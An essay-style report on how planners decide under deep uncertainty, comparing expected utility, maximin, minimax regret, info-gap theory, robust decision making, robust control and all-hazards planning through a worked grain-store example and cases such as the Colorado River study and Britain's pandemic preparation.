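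Crop failure from any cause is a harder case, because the plausible values of *q* lie on both sides of 25 per cent. Even if the council declines to choose a value, it acts as though *q* were below 25 per cent when it accepts the 1 per cent chance of a flaw and stays lean. Defenders can fairly say that the council was already making this guess, and that the formula lets the council see it and argue about it. Planners might also look for evidence in records of how often comparable forecasts have failed, if such records exist.

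A better answer is to reduce the chance of a flaw until *q* no longer affects the choice. Suppose a second team, using different data and methods, also finds that crop failure has a chance of about one in a million. If its study has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, independent of any flaw in the first, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Even if crop failure were certain in that case, the total probability of crop failure would be only about 1 in 10,000, and the lean system would be the better choice. But if the teams share an assumption that has a 1 in 200 chance of being false, the store is the better choice again once *q* passes about 50 per cent.

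Ord and colleagues suggest other ways to find flaws. Analysts can check whether a method that predicts few great disasters also predicts the right number of small ones. Other people can repeat the calculations. An institution can set up a "blue" team to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team to argue that the danger is real. The teams then take turns criticising each other's work. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Each works best where planners can get independent data or independent people, and planners worried about a single region's harvest may have little of either.

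Combining everything into one probability also hides how strong the evidence is. A chance of 1 in 1,000 based on centuries of harvest records leads to the same choice as one obtained by multiplying 1 per cent by a guess of 10 per cent, but the council has much more reason to keep investigating the second. In *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, Assa (2026) argues that probability alone does not show how far an institution is entitled to rely on a claim about risk. Assa would separate claims an institution can certify from those it only acts on for now, and record gaps in the evidence in an audit separate from the risk estimates. The council could do this and still use the formula.

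Another limit, which more evidence would not remove, is that the formula corrects only the probability of an outcome the planner has already named. P(X | not-A) can account for an unforeseen blight because the planner can name crop failure without being able to list its causes. But a flaw in the study might also mean that the grain would rot, or that the region would face some trouble unrelated to food. The values in the table would then be wrong too, and correcting the probability of crop failure would not fix them.

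## The case for choosing what holds up if the model is wrong

A planner who doubts the values in her table as well as the probabilities can choose an option whose results would be acceptable even if the model were wrong in many different ways, instead of the one that scores best in the model. Such an option usually scores a little lower if the model is right. Several rules for choosing this way need fewer probabilities than expected utility does, or none, and they differ mainly in how they describe the ways a model could be wrong.

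### Maximin and the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known of these rules, maximin, in the 1940s. The planner finds the worst result that each option could have, then chooses the option whose worst result is best. If *v*(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* in state *s*, she chooses the option with the largest value of

min *v*(*a*, *s*)

where the minimum runs over all the states. The rule uses no probabilities. The engineer Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, quotes Wald's reason for doing without them. In most applications, Wald thought, nobody can assume that a probability distribution over the possibilities even exists, and where one does exist it is usually unknown.

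In the grain-store example, the worst result is −10,000 for both options, because neither helps in the hopeless catastrophe. Maximin therefore gives the region no reason to prefer either, although the tied state had no effect on the comparison of expected utilities. A small difference in that state would decide the choice by itself. If the store scored −9,990 there, maximin would require the region to build it, even if the cost cut the value of ordinary years to −9,000.

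One way to break the tie, called leximin, is to compare the next-worst results. The store then wins, with −200 against −1,000. It still wins if the planner adds the state in which the store backfires, which lowers its next-worst result to −700. Another way is to leave the hopeless catastrophe out of the comparison, because nobody can do anything about it. Ben-Haim says worst-case planning is useful only when the analyst can name a meaningful worst case. A plan that guarded against everything the laws of science allow could be uselessly cautious, and when people understand a process poorly, they may be unable to identify the limits of what is possible.

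In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a milder version of maximin. Like robust optimisation in the Brazilian shelter study, it ranks each option by its expected utility under the worst probabilities in a set. Suppose the planner puts the chance of crop failure between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and leaves out the hopeless and backfire states. The lowest expected utility is 89 for the lean system and 95.02 for the store, so she builds the store. If she lowers the top of the range to 1 in 1,000, the figures are 98.9 and 97.7, and she keeps the lean system. The bottom of the range doesn't affect her choice.

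### Minimax regret

In 1951 Savage proposed judging options by regret instead of by their worst results. Regret is how much worse an option does in a given state than the best option for that state:

regret(*a*, *s*) = max *v*(*b*, *s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*)

where the maximum runs over every available option *b*. Under minimax regret, the planner finds the greatest regret each option could cause and chooses the option for which it is smallest.

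| State | Regret from staying lean | Regret from building the store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary years | 0 | 2 |
| Severe crop failure | 800 | 0 |
| Hopeless catastrophe | 0 | 0 |
| The store backfires | 0 | 800 |

Without the last row, the greatest regret is 800 for the lean system and 2 for the store, so the planner builds the store. The hopeless catastrophe does not affect this decision, because both options turn out equally badly in it and neither produces any regret. This is a considerable advantage over maximin. The rule also suits an official who cannot defend any particular probability but will have to explain afterwards why the region did so much worse than it could have.

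Ignoring probability in this way can also lead to absurd precautions. If a nearby supernova were the only possible cause of crop failure, the greatest regrets would still be 800 and 2, so the region would build a store even though the event is about 25,000 times too unlikely to justify one. When there are only two options, comparing their greatest regrets amounts to treating the two states in which those regrets occur as equally likely, and few people would say that a ruined harvest is as likely as 50 ordinary years.

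Adding the backfire state makes the greatest regret 800 for both options, so the rule no longer favours either. If the poisoned grain did one more unit of harm, the rule would favour staying lean, however improbable the poisoning was. The result therefore depends on whether somebody thought of the mould and how much damage they imagined.

The minimax-regret choice also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose an official proposes 50 years of strict rationing, with a value of 0 if the crop fails, −10,000 in the hopeless catastrophe and −900 in the other two states. The best result in a crop failure is now 0, which raises the greatest regret from staying lean to 1,000. The greatest regret is also 1,000 for rationing but still 800 for the store. Adding rationing therefore breaks the tie between staying lean and the store in favour of the store, even though the planner rejects rationing.

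### How wrong the model can be

A planner using Ben-Haim's own method, info-gap theory, works out how wrong her model could be before the result became unacceptable, rather than how bad the worst case is, as in Wald's maximin. She does not have to say how large the error might be.

She begins with a best estimate of some uncertain quantity, written *ũ*. Around it she draws a region that contains every value differing from the estimate by no more than a fraction *α* of it:

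*U*(*α*) = {*u* : |*u* − *ũ*| ≤ *αũ*}

*Robust Satisficing Decision Making for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Complex Missions* (2016) uses this form and states two conditions that any such region must meet. The region contains only the estimate when *α* is zero, and a region with a larger *α* includes every region with a smaller one. The planner then sets a target, the lowest result she would accept. For each option, she finds the largest *α* at which the option still meets the target everywhere in the region. This *α* is the option's robustness, and she chooses the most robust option.

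Suppose the region's best estimate of the chance of crop failure is 1 in 1,000, and the planner again leaves out the hopeless and backfire states. The lean system then has an expected utility of 98.9 and the store 97.7, so a planner who trusted the estimate would keep the lean system. An info-gap planner would compare how high the chance of crop failure could go before each option missed her target.

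| Lowest acceptable expected utility | Lean meets it up to a chance of | Store meets it up to a chance of | More robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98 | 1 in 550 | Misses it at the estimate | Lean |
| 97 | 1 in 367 | 1 in 298 | Store |
| 90 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 37 | Store |
| 50 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 6 | Store |

With a target of 90, the lean system is acceptable until the true chance is about 9 times the estimate, and the store until it is about 27 times. If her estimate is right, the planner gives up 1.2 units of expected utility by choosing the store for that extra margin. The lean system has the larger margin when the target is above about 97.3, the expected utility of both options at the break-even chance of 1 in 401.

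Ben-Haim calls such a change a preference reversal and thinks it is appropriate, because the right choice depends on what people need. He calls the general approach robust satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Ben-Haim notes that stockbrokers advertise that they maximise their clients' wealth, but at the end of the year they boast of having beaten other brokers, which is a target. He accepts maximising when the model is correct, but argues that under severe uncertainty the probabilities are likely to be wrong, especially for the rare events a planner most wants to avoid.

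He also claims that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even though the planner finds it without using probabilities. In the simplest case, she knows exactly what the familiar option will deliver. If that meets her target, she is certain to succeed by keeping it. If it doesn't, she is certain to fail by keeping it, so the untried option is at least as likely to succeed.

The argument carries over to the grain store. The store reaches a target of 90 at every chance of crop failure at which the lean system does, so it is at least as likely to reach the target whatever anyone believes about the true chance. But this works because the planner is unsure only about the chance of crop failure. If she is also unsure how likely the store is to backfire, the store will miss the target in some cases where the lean system reaches it. She would then need probabilities to know which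 option is more likely to reach the target. Ben-Haim accepts that robustness does not always match the chance of success.

*Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence* applies the method to tuberculosis control. It ranks measures by how large the fractional error in a disease model's parameters could be with the outcome still acceptable. Smithson and Ben-Haim (2015), in *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?*, extend the idea to problems too uncertain and complicated for a realistic model, where they recommend adaptability as a substitute for calculated robustness. They advise planners to expect more surprises than seems natural, keep several options open, and prefer actions whose effects they can observe and steer over those that use up resources or are hard to reverse.

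Their example is the medical response to SARS in Vietnam in 2003. When a traveller brought the disease to a hospital in Hanoi, nobody had identified the virus, so doctors had no reliable estimate from which to measure possible error. Isolating patients and protecting staff fitted the advice, because doctors could tighten or relax these measures as they learned how the disease spread. By the end of April, the World Health Organization had declared Vietnam the first country to contain its outbreak. The case illustrates the advice, but one success is weak evidence for it, and the doctors had not used info-gap theory to decide what to do.

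### The objection that the search is local

The mathematician Sniedovich, at the University of Melbourne, argues that info-gap theory is thoroughly unsuitable for severe uncertainty. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), he also disputes its novelty, arguing that its measure of robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin. Suppose the planner chooses *α* along with the option. She scores *α* at every point in the region where the option meets the target, and zero at every other point in it. Her worst score is then *α* if the option meets the target throughout the region, and zero otherwise. By maximising this worst score, she finds the largest tolerable error, as info-gap theory prescribes. In *Risk Analysis 101*, Sniedovich adds that the same measure had been in use since about 1960 under the name "radius of stability".

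His more damaging criticism is that the search starts at the estimate, works outwards and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't test how an option performs beyond that point. *Second Opinion*, on his website, gives an example with an uncertain quantity that could lie far from zero in either direction. One option meets the target only when the quantity is between −1.429 and 1.429. The other meets it everywhere except in two narrow bands, from −2.78 to −1.23 and from 1.23 to 2.78. With an estimate of zero, the first option can tolerate an error of 1.429 and the second only 1.23. Info-gap theory therefore ranks the first option higher, even though that option fails almost everywhere.

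A planner with a good estimate might reasonably choose the first option, since the truth would probably be near zero. But Ben-Haim offers the method for cases where the estimate may be very poor. Sniedovich considers it absurd that supporters have proposed the method for unknown unknowns and for black swans, Nassim Taleb's term for rare and momentous events that nobody expected.

Ben-Haim rejected this criticism, arguing that every theory of robustness has to start from the models people have, and that starting there does not make a theory local. The larger the error an option can tolerate, the further from her estimate the planner can trust it. She has to judge how much tolerance is enough.

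This defends the measure well, but the ranking less well. If the region knows that the store would remain acceptable even at 27 times the estimated chance of crop failure, it can compare that margin with past errors in similar forecasts. In Sniedovich's example, however, perhaps neither option tolerates an error large enough to justify confidence. Ranking them by robustness then doesn't show which would do better if the truth were far from the estimate, so the planner would have to examine those distant cases directly.

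### Looking for the conditions of failure

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan and use a computer to simulate its results in thousands of possible futures. They search those results for the conditions that the failures have in common, change the plan to cope with them, and run the simulations again. Nobody has to agree at the start on how likely each future is.

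One of the method's most extensive applications was to the Colorado River, which supplies water or power to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010 the seven states that share the river began a study with the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that works with them to manage it. They combined possible river flows, taken from historical records, evidence of ancient climates and climate models, with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules to produce 23,508 futures. A model of the river and its 12 reservoirs then simulated each future month by month until 2060.

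The analysts tested the system against two main targets. The first was that at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) should flow from the upper states to the lower ones, averaged over ten years. The second was that the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, should stay above 1,000 feet.

With no change in management, the system could miss both targets in many futures. In the computer search, the lower states were vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The historical record already included such conditions, so planners could take the weakness seriously without accepting any forecast of climate change.

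The study then tested four packages of measures, which included desalination, wastewater reuse, and conservation in cities and on farms. In the simulations, managers added the measures in a package one at a time, moving to the next when the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years fell below set limits. In futures with a declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost 5.5 to 7.5 billion dollars a year. A package that put more weight on the environment cost 4.75 to 5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

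In follow-up work, Bloom compared adaptive plans like these with two fixed ones and found that no plan was best in every future. Keeping the current management led to high regret in dry futures, and adopting every measure regardless of conditions led to high regret in wet ones. The adaptive plans avoided both extremes, although some still invested too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Acting at earlier warning signs meant the system missed its targets in fewer futures, but it could also raise the cost.

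Bloom's analysis also reintroduced probabilities later. If the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30 per cent, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the states would need more radical changes, such as new pricing or water markets. Planners could debate whether the chance was above or below that figure without agreeing on an exact number. The states have since gone ahead with the measures that caused the least regret. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* extends the approach to help with new rules for sharing shortages, which are due by 2026.

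The Colorado study shows that the method can find a specific weakness in an existing plan. Its evidence that the new plans are better comes entirely from simulations, so an error in the river model could affect every comparison.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) also ask whether robust satisficing is plausible only because people tacitly use the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. For instance, a planner who prefers one plan to another because it succeeds in 80 per cent of the simulated futures rather than 60 per cent seems to be treating every future as equally likely. They also ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable plan when she could look for the best one and count robustness among its merits. If two plans meet every target in every future but one always costs less, robustness alone gives no reason to choose the cheaper plan, though it would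 be odd to choose the other.

### A penalty for leaving the model

Economists have developed a rule that keeps the model's probabilities without fully trusting them. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent based it on control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft. The planner has a model that gives probabilities *q*, but she considers other probabilities *p* that might be the true ones. She values an option as

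*V*(*a*) = min [expected utility of *a* under *p* + *λ* × *R*(*p*‖*q*)]

where the minimum runs over every possible *p*. *R* is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when *p* and *q* are the same and grows as they move apart. *λ* is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. It may help to imagine an opponent who picks the probabilities that would hurt the planner most but has to pay for every departure from her model. With a high *λ*, departures are expensive and the planner mostly follows the model. A low *λ* represents a greater fear that the model is wrong.

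For a single model, the minimum has an exact solution:

*V*(*a*) = −*λ* log E[e^(−*v*(*a*, *s*)/*λ*)]

where E is the average under the model's own probabilities. The planner can therefore calculate the result without listing the alternatives. The table applies the formula to the grain store, again with a crop-failure chance of 1 in 1,000 in the model and without the hopeless and backfire states.

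| *λ* | Chance of crop failure used to judge lean | Value of lean | Value of store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (full trust) | 1 in 1,000 | 98.9 | 97.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| 500 | 1 in 112 | 96.0 | 97.6 |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 56.4 | 97.3 |

When *λ* is 500, the imagined opponent raises the chance of crop failure under the lean system to about 1 in 112. This lowers the system's expected utility to 90.15, and the penalty adds back 5.85, for a total of 96.0. The opponent raises the chance to only about 1 in 551 for the store, because a crop failure does much less harm there. The planner thus becomes more pessimistic about the options that depend most on the model being right. Her choice changes between *λ* = 1,000 and *λ* = 500, and she cannot determine from the grain-store table which value to use.

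*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to a planner with several models, such as a government that has to set climate policy using rival climate models. It separates uncertainty about which model is right from the suspicion that none of them is. The penalty depends on the distance from *p* to the nearest model in the set. If the penalty for leaving the set is infinite, the planner worries only about which model is right, and the rule becomes maximin over the set's expected utilities. If the penalty is finite, the planner also gives some weight to probabilities that no model supports, which Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call a "protective belt".

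They derive the rule from conditions on preference, much as Savage derived expected utility. One condition, which they call caution, is that the planner takes a certain result over an uncertain one unless she has established that the uncertain one is at least as good. This must hold under every one of her models, after allowing for each model's possible errors. Someone who thinks this too timid can reject the condition, and the paper also explores less extreme rules. Some people who want robustness prefer a different family of methods. In *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic*, Van den End and Ben-Haim (2021) compare robust control with robust satisficing and prefer the second.

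With relative entropy and similar measures, the penalty rule takes no account of events to which *q* gives zero probability, because the penalty is infinite for any *p* that gives such an event a positive probability. Suppose the region's model contains only ordinary years, so that crop failure has a probability of zero. The formula then gives the lean system a value of 100 and the store 98, whatever *λ* is, so a planner who greatly fears that her model is wrong would choose the lean system, just as one who trusts it completely would.

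This follows from another of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' conditions, which requires the planner to be indifferent between two options if they are certain to give the same results under every model. Dropping the condition would allow other measures of distance, which need not put an infinite penalty on such events. A planner with several models can consider an alternative that gives weight to crop failure if at least one model in the set does. Either way, somebody first has to include crop failure among the possible states.

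### The region of error is itself a model

The planner must supply a list of states, a range of probabilities, a region around an estimate or a set of futures to simulate before any of these rules can protect her. If she varies only the chance of crop failure, she will not discover that mould might poison the store, however far she extends the region. The 23,508 futures of the Colorado study varied the river's flow, the demand for water and the operating rules. Simulations can reveal a dangerous combination of these factors that nobody had noticed, but they cannot reveal the effect of a broken dam unless someone includes one in the model.

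Even the factors on the list require assumptions. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities* (2020), which also concerns the Colorado basin, warns that analysts who try to stay neutral about the future still have to assume a range for each uncertain factor and often treat the factors as independent. These assumptions could change which policies look most robust. *Defining robustness, vulnerabilities, and consequential scenarios* finds that a water user's robustness also varies significantly with the size and frequency of shortages considered acceptable.

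If a planner responds by widening the region, her choice depends more on remote possibilities. In the shelter study from Brazil, the methods that allowed for every outcome within a wide range left more people without shelter than planning with an ordinary estimate of the probabilities did. In the grain-store example, a region wide enough to include everything would include the hopeless catastrophe, and maximin would again give no answer. It would also include both the failures that favour the store and those that favour the lean system. The planner would then have to decide which to take more seriously, which means judging how likely they are, even if she doesn't write down a number.

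## The case for preparing for consequences whatever the cause

The region's planners will never finish listing everything that could ruin a harvest, but they can list what a ruined harvest does to people without knowing the cause, and that list is much shorter. Emergency planners often take this approach, usually called all-hazards planning. They start from the damage, such as a loss of power or transport, or more patients than the hospitals can treat, and ask what would help people through it.

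The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden have each planned for the consequences that different incidents share, including disruption to utilities, transport and health care, according to Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria, a risk adviser at the OECD. His talk is reported in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the proceedings of a workshop. The OECD intends this all-hazards approach to deal with "unknown unknowns" as well as dangers that planners can name.

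### Many causes and few kinds of damage

Planning of this kind can cover an unforeseen event because causes vary much more than their effects do. At the same National Academies workshop, John Organek of the Electric Infrastructure Security Council described "black sky" events, power cuts that last more than 30 days and cover a large part of the United States. A solar storm or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could cause one. A grid can also collapse without an attack or a storm, as in August 2003, when a seemingly harmless fault set off failures across the eastern United States and Canada. Generators that can restart a dead grid are useful in all these cases, and would also be useful after a collapse that nobody can explain.

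Researchers who study disasters separate the hazard, such as an earthquake, from the vulnerability of whatever it strikes, such as badly built houses. In a guide to this research on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nathaniel Cooke writes that the outcome usually depends more on vulnerability than on the hazard. An asteroid threatens humanity largely because people rely on systems its impact could destroy. A planner can often find those systems by studying her own region, which is easier than listing everything that might hit it.

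Planning by effects is not always better than planning by causes. Suppose the chance of a severe crop failure over 50 years is 1 in 200, and the region can take only one precaution, which lowers utility by 2 units. The store gains 800 units whatever ruins the crop. A programme against wheat blight would save the whole harvest from blight, leaving the region with 98 units instead of −1,000, but would do nothing against other causes. The table shows how much each precaution adds to expected utility compared with staying lean.

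| Share of the risk that comes from blight | Blight programme | Store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| 73% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 100% | +3.5 | +2.0 |

The store is the better choice unless blight accounts for nearly three-quarters of the risk. The planner doesn't need to know how the rest divides among volcanoes, wars and causes nobody has listed. She still needs a rough estimate of the total risk, because the store is a waste if the chance of crop failure from all causes is below 1 in 401. Planning by effects therefore helps her decide what to prepare, but not how much to spend.

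### Food without a harvest

A large asteroid, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could each fill the upper air with dust, sulphur or soot and dim the Sun for years. A nearby supernova could damage crops by letting in ultraviolet light. In each case people would have too little to eat, and stored food would help only until it ran out.

In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce looked for foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight after a catastrophe that blocked the sun. These are now often called resilient foods. Mushrooms grow on dead wood, some bacteria turn natural gas into protein, and factories can make sugar from plant fibre. Other researchers have studied moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator and farming seaweed. In a 2024 simulation of the oceans after a nuclear war, Florian Jehn and colleagues found that within about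 a year seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's food demand, counting seaweed used for animal feed and biofuel as well as food. The main limit was how fast people could build the farms.

The research supports planning by effects, since the same few foods could help after several different disasters. But which foods would help still depends partly on what destroyed the harvest. In the simulation, seaweed grew well partly because a colder surface lets the sea mix and brings up nutrients. A supernova would not dim the sky and cool the sea in this way, and the extra UVB might harm seaweed near the surface along with the plankton. Bacteria in a tank would be safe from both problems, but a war might destroy the tank or cut off its gas. A wheat disease would leave most other crops growing normally, so the region would need none of these foods.

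A planner who prepares for effects can still use named causes as test cases, checking whether each general precaution would work after an eruption, a war and a blight. A precaution that passes several dissimilar tests is more likely to work against a cause nobody has thought of, though the tests cannot guarantee it.

### Reserves, spare capacity and hedges

A reserve such as the grain store is available immediately, but it holds only what somebody chose to put in it. Spare capacity takes longer to use but can meet a wider range of needs. Santamaria told the National Academies workshop that Spain was working out how to switch its factories quickly to making whatever a crisis required, instead of building stockpiles for particular events. This suits a shortage that develops over months, but a factory that could make food next year would be too late for people who need it next week. A region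 may therefore want a small reserve to last until the spare capacity comes into use.

Warning makes spare capacity much more valuable. The plasma that causes a magnetic storm takes a couple of days to reach Earth from the Sun. Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey said that when grid operators see an eruption that might cause a storm, they often add generating capacity and prepare to reroute electricity. They therefore do not have to run the extra plant all year.

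Reversible choices also protect the region against surprises, since it can change its plans when it learns more. It could rent granaries for ten years instead of building them, or keep its old wheat varieties while most farmers grow a new one. Keeping a choice open usually costs money, which is wasted if a disaster comes before the region can switch.

A hedge is an arrangement that reduces the harm when things go badly. An umbrella is a hedge against rain, though it doesn't make rain less likely. A region could hedge against a bad harvest by paying its neighbour a yearly fee for the right to buy grain at a fixed price. That would probably be cheaper than storing its own grain, but stored grain would not depend on the neighbour's survival. If dust dimmed the Sun over both regions, the neighbour would have no grain to sell and might have no working government to honour the contract. Financial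 hedges fail in the same way when a disaster is large enough to ruin whoever promised to pay.

Some risks cannot be hedged, such as the hopeless catastrophe in the grain-store table. People who expect such a catastrophe still have reason to prepare for the cases in which preparing would help. Suppose the planners are 90 per cent sure that the hopeless catastrophe is coming, and consider ordinary years 99 times as likely as crop failure in the remaining 10 per cent. The store still beats the lean system by 0.6 units. Without the hopeless state, its lead would be 6.0 units, so the 90 per cent chance of catastrophe reduces the lead tenfold without changing which option is better.

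### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues think that some consequences justify precaution almost regardless of their modelled probability. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) they consider ruin, a permanent loss that good years cannot offset. If 100 regions each run a 1 per cent risk of ruin once, about 99 survive. If one region runs the same risk 100 times in a row, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The average result across many regions is therefore a poor guide for a single region that faces the risk repeatedly.

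Taleb and colleagues conclude that if an action might cause irreversible global harm, its proponents should have to show that it is safe. Doubt about the model strengthens their case because it makes extreme outcomes harder to rule out. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which could spread everywhere, but not to small-scale nuclear power, because they expect the harm from an accident to stay local.

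Repeated risks do add up, but a planner can include this in an expected utility calculation by counting the later periods that would be lost to ruin. The size of the risk also matters, and some risks stay small even over long periods. The chance of a supernova within 20 parsecs is only about 1 in 100,000 over 5,000 years. If ruin counted as infinitely bad, the planner could not choose between options, because every option carries some chance of ruin and would therefore be infinitely bad.

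The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because every choice carries some risk. Taleb and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting their principle to global, irreversible harm, which excludes most everyday risks. But the problem remains when both choices could end in ruin. A new wheat might spread an unknown defect to every field in the world, but banning it might leave the world dependent on an old wheat that a new disease could destroy. The planner then has to judge which disaster is more likely, even though the principle was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

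The argument for preparing for consequences whatever their cause is useful for deciding what to protect first. A region that eats its seed grain in a bad year has nothing to plant the next year, so a hard winter becomes a permanent loss. Keeping the seed grain separate takes little effort, and it helps no matter what made the winter hard.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain's preparation for a pandemic is the best-documented recent test of planning around a named cause. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry into the country's handling of Covid-19, concluded in her *Module 1 report* (2024) that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

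The government's risk assessments grouped dangers and represented each group by one "reasonable worst-case scenario". They left out scenarios below a likelihood threshold, which in 2014 and 2016 was a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. Infectious disease had two scenarios. In the 2019 assessment, pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people and make half the population ill, while any other new disease would kill 200 and make 2,000 ill. Officials had based the second scenario on the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak, caused by a coronavirus that never spread widely enough to become a pandemic.

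Planners also assumed that influenza would spread whatever the government did, but that basic contact tracing would control the new disease in the other scenario. Covid-19 matched neither scenario. It spread on the scale expected of influenza, but the country had no system ready to test, trace and isolate people on that scale.

In Savage's terms, the planners had merged states that they should have kept separate. Influenza could stand for every pandemic in deciding how many hospital beds to provide, but not in deciding whether to invest in contact tracing. The likelihood threshold was not the problem, since Hallett found that SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and she rejected the claim that it was a black swan. In this report's terms, it was a known omission, so the case is weak evidence about how to prepare for events nobody has imagined.

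The British strategy, written in 2011, was partly a plan for consequences. It was presented as adaptable to other diseases, and one of its main aims was to manage effects. Local services were asked to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Hallett criticised the strategy for treating those deaths as inevitable and barely considering how to prevent them. Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, told her that this was a much bigger error than planning for influenza rather than a coronavirus. He had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months when the pandemic began, and had an interest in blaming its doctrine. A planner who thinks only about consequences can easily make the same error, because preventing an event usually requires knowing something about its cause.

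A risk register can also be too vague to plan from. The Welsh government's corporate risk register for 2019 did not mention pandemic influenza, and covered civil emergencies of every type with the phrase "disruption event". Nobody could have worked out from that phrase what to buy or whom to train. The head of the Welsh civil service admitted to the inquiry that the risks were too general and had probably given false reassurance.

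Several senior witnesses wanted something between a list of causes and a phrase like that. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, said that nobody could keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some generic capabilities are useful across many of them. Katharine Hammond, who had run the secretariat that wrote the assessments, defended the old system. She said that it was not reasonable to plan for everything and that her staff did not have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios.

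Hallett recommended that the governments of the UK stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. She wanted them to consider how to prevent each emergency as well as how to cope with it, and to take account of how risks combine and what the country can actually do. She also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the system in 2021, that likelihood should count for less in setting priorities. She was therefore calling for better planning by cause as well as better general capabilities. The report gives good reasons to think that both would have helped, but one pandemic is not enough evidence to estimate how many lives they would have saved.

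In its formal response in January, the UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with the recommendations. By July it had rejected the proposal for a single strategy covering every such emergency in all four nations, which it thought would be unwieldy and unsuited to devolved government. In that month's progress update, the UK Government (2025) also announced that it would review how it assesses risk and had begun work with the Academy on a pilot that considers the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them.

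In March 2026 the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. It commits the four nations to building underlying capabilities for future pandemics, with improvements in England due by 2030. According to the government's press release, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the £1 billion will go towards vaccines, surveillance and the ability to test the whole population. Ministers will also draft a bill with legal powers for a range of pathogens. The strategy drew on early findings from a national exercise in autumn 2025, whose full report is due this winter. It comes much closer than the 2011 strategy to planning by effects, but only for disease.

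### Paying for readiness

General preparation costs money every year, and in most years it has no visible benefit. In 2018–2019 the health department in Northern Ireland recorded the risk that its services might be unable to respond to the consequences of *any* emergency, a clear example of planning by effects. Hallett found that the department had not done enough to address this risk, and heard that it lacked the resources. Attention also fades. Scottish ministers had planned to meet every six months to oversee pandemic preparations. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) reports that they received a written update early this year instead of meeting, and had not set a date for the next meeting.

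Supporters of preparation often cite high returns. Alice Hill of the Council on Foreign Relations told the National Academies workshop that each dollar spent well on reducing disaster risk saves about 6 dollars of damage in richer countries, and that stronger building codes save 11 dollars per dollar spent. She was speaking mainly about climate-related disasters such as floods and fires, which happen often enough for people to count the losses. Nobody can calculate a similar return for a precaution against unforeseen events, because there is no record of how often it would be needed.

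It is even hard to tell whether a precaution works. In 2019 an international index ranked the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. During the cold spell of February 2021, the Texas grid came within five minutes of a complete collapse, and only 7 of the 13 generators meant to restart it were available. The industry had often rehearsed a restart but had never had to carry one out. Regular tests on real equipment would catch some of these failures. Others come from the precautions themselves. Cooke notes that added safety features can make a system more complicated and its operators more complacent.

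The list of effects can also be incomplete. British planners had considered sickness, deaths and overloaded hospitals, but not an order for the whole population to stay at home. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that the Treasury had not planned for a lockdown lasting months, and that he knew of no Western finance ministry that had. The British economy shrank by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and children lost months of schooling. A stock of masks or hospital beds could do little about either. General capabilities such as sound public finances did help, because the government could borrow to support people's incomes. But nobody had chosen that protection with a lockdown in mind, and a planner who relies on a list of effects cannot know which kinds of damage it omits.

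## The case for treating the unforeseen as a separate kind of ignorance

A plan can leave out an event that nobody has judged improbable, as Britain's left out a long lockdown. Some economists and philosophers think decision theory needs separate rules for such gaps, because a planner cannot assign a probability or a value to something she has not thought of. They have tried to work out how she should change her beliefs after a surprise and how she can allow for surprises beforehand.

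### Missing states and improbable states

A planner can add a nearby supernova to the grain-store table and check whether it affects her choice, but she cannot do this with a wheat disease she has never imagined. Leaving the disease out has the same effect on her calculation as giving it a probability of zero, though she never chose that probability and may have no reason for it.

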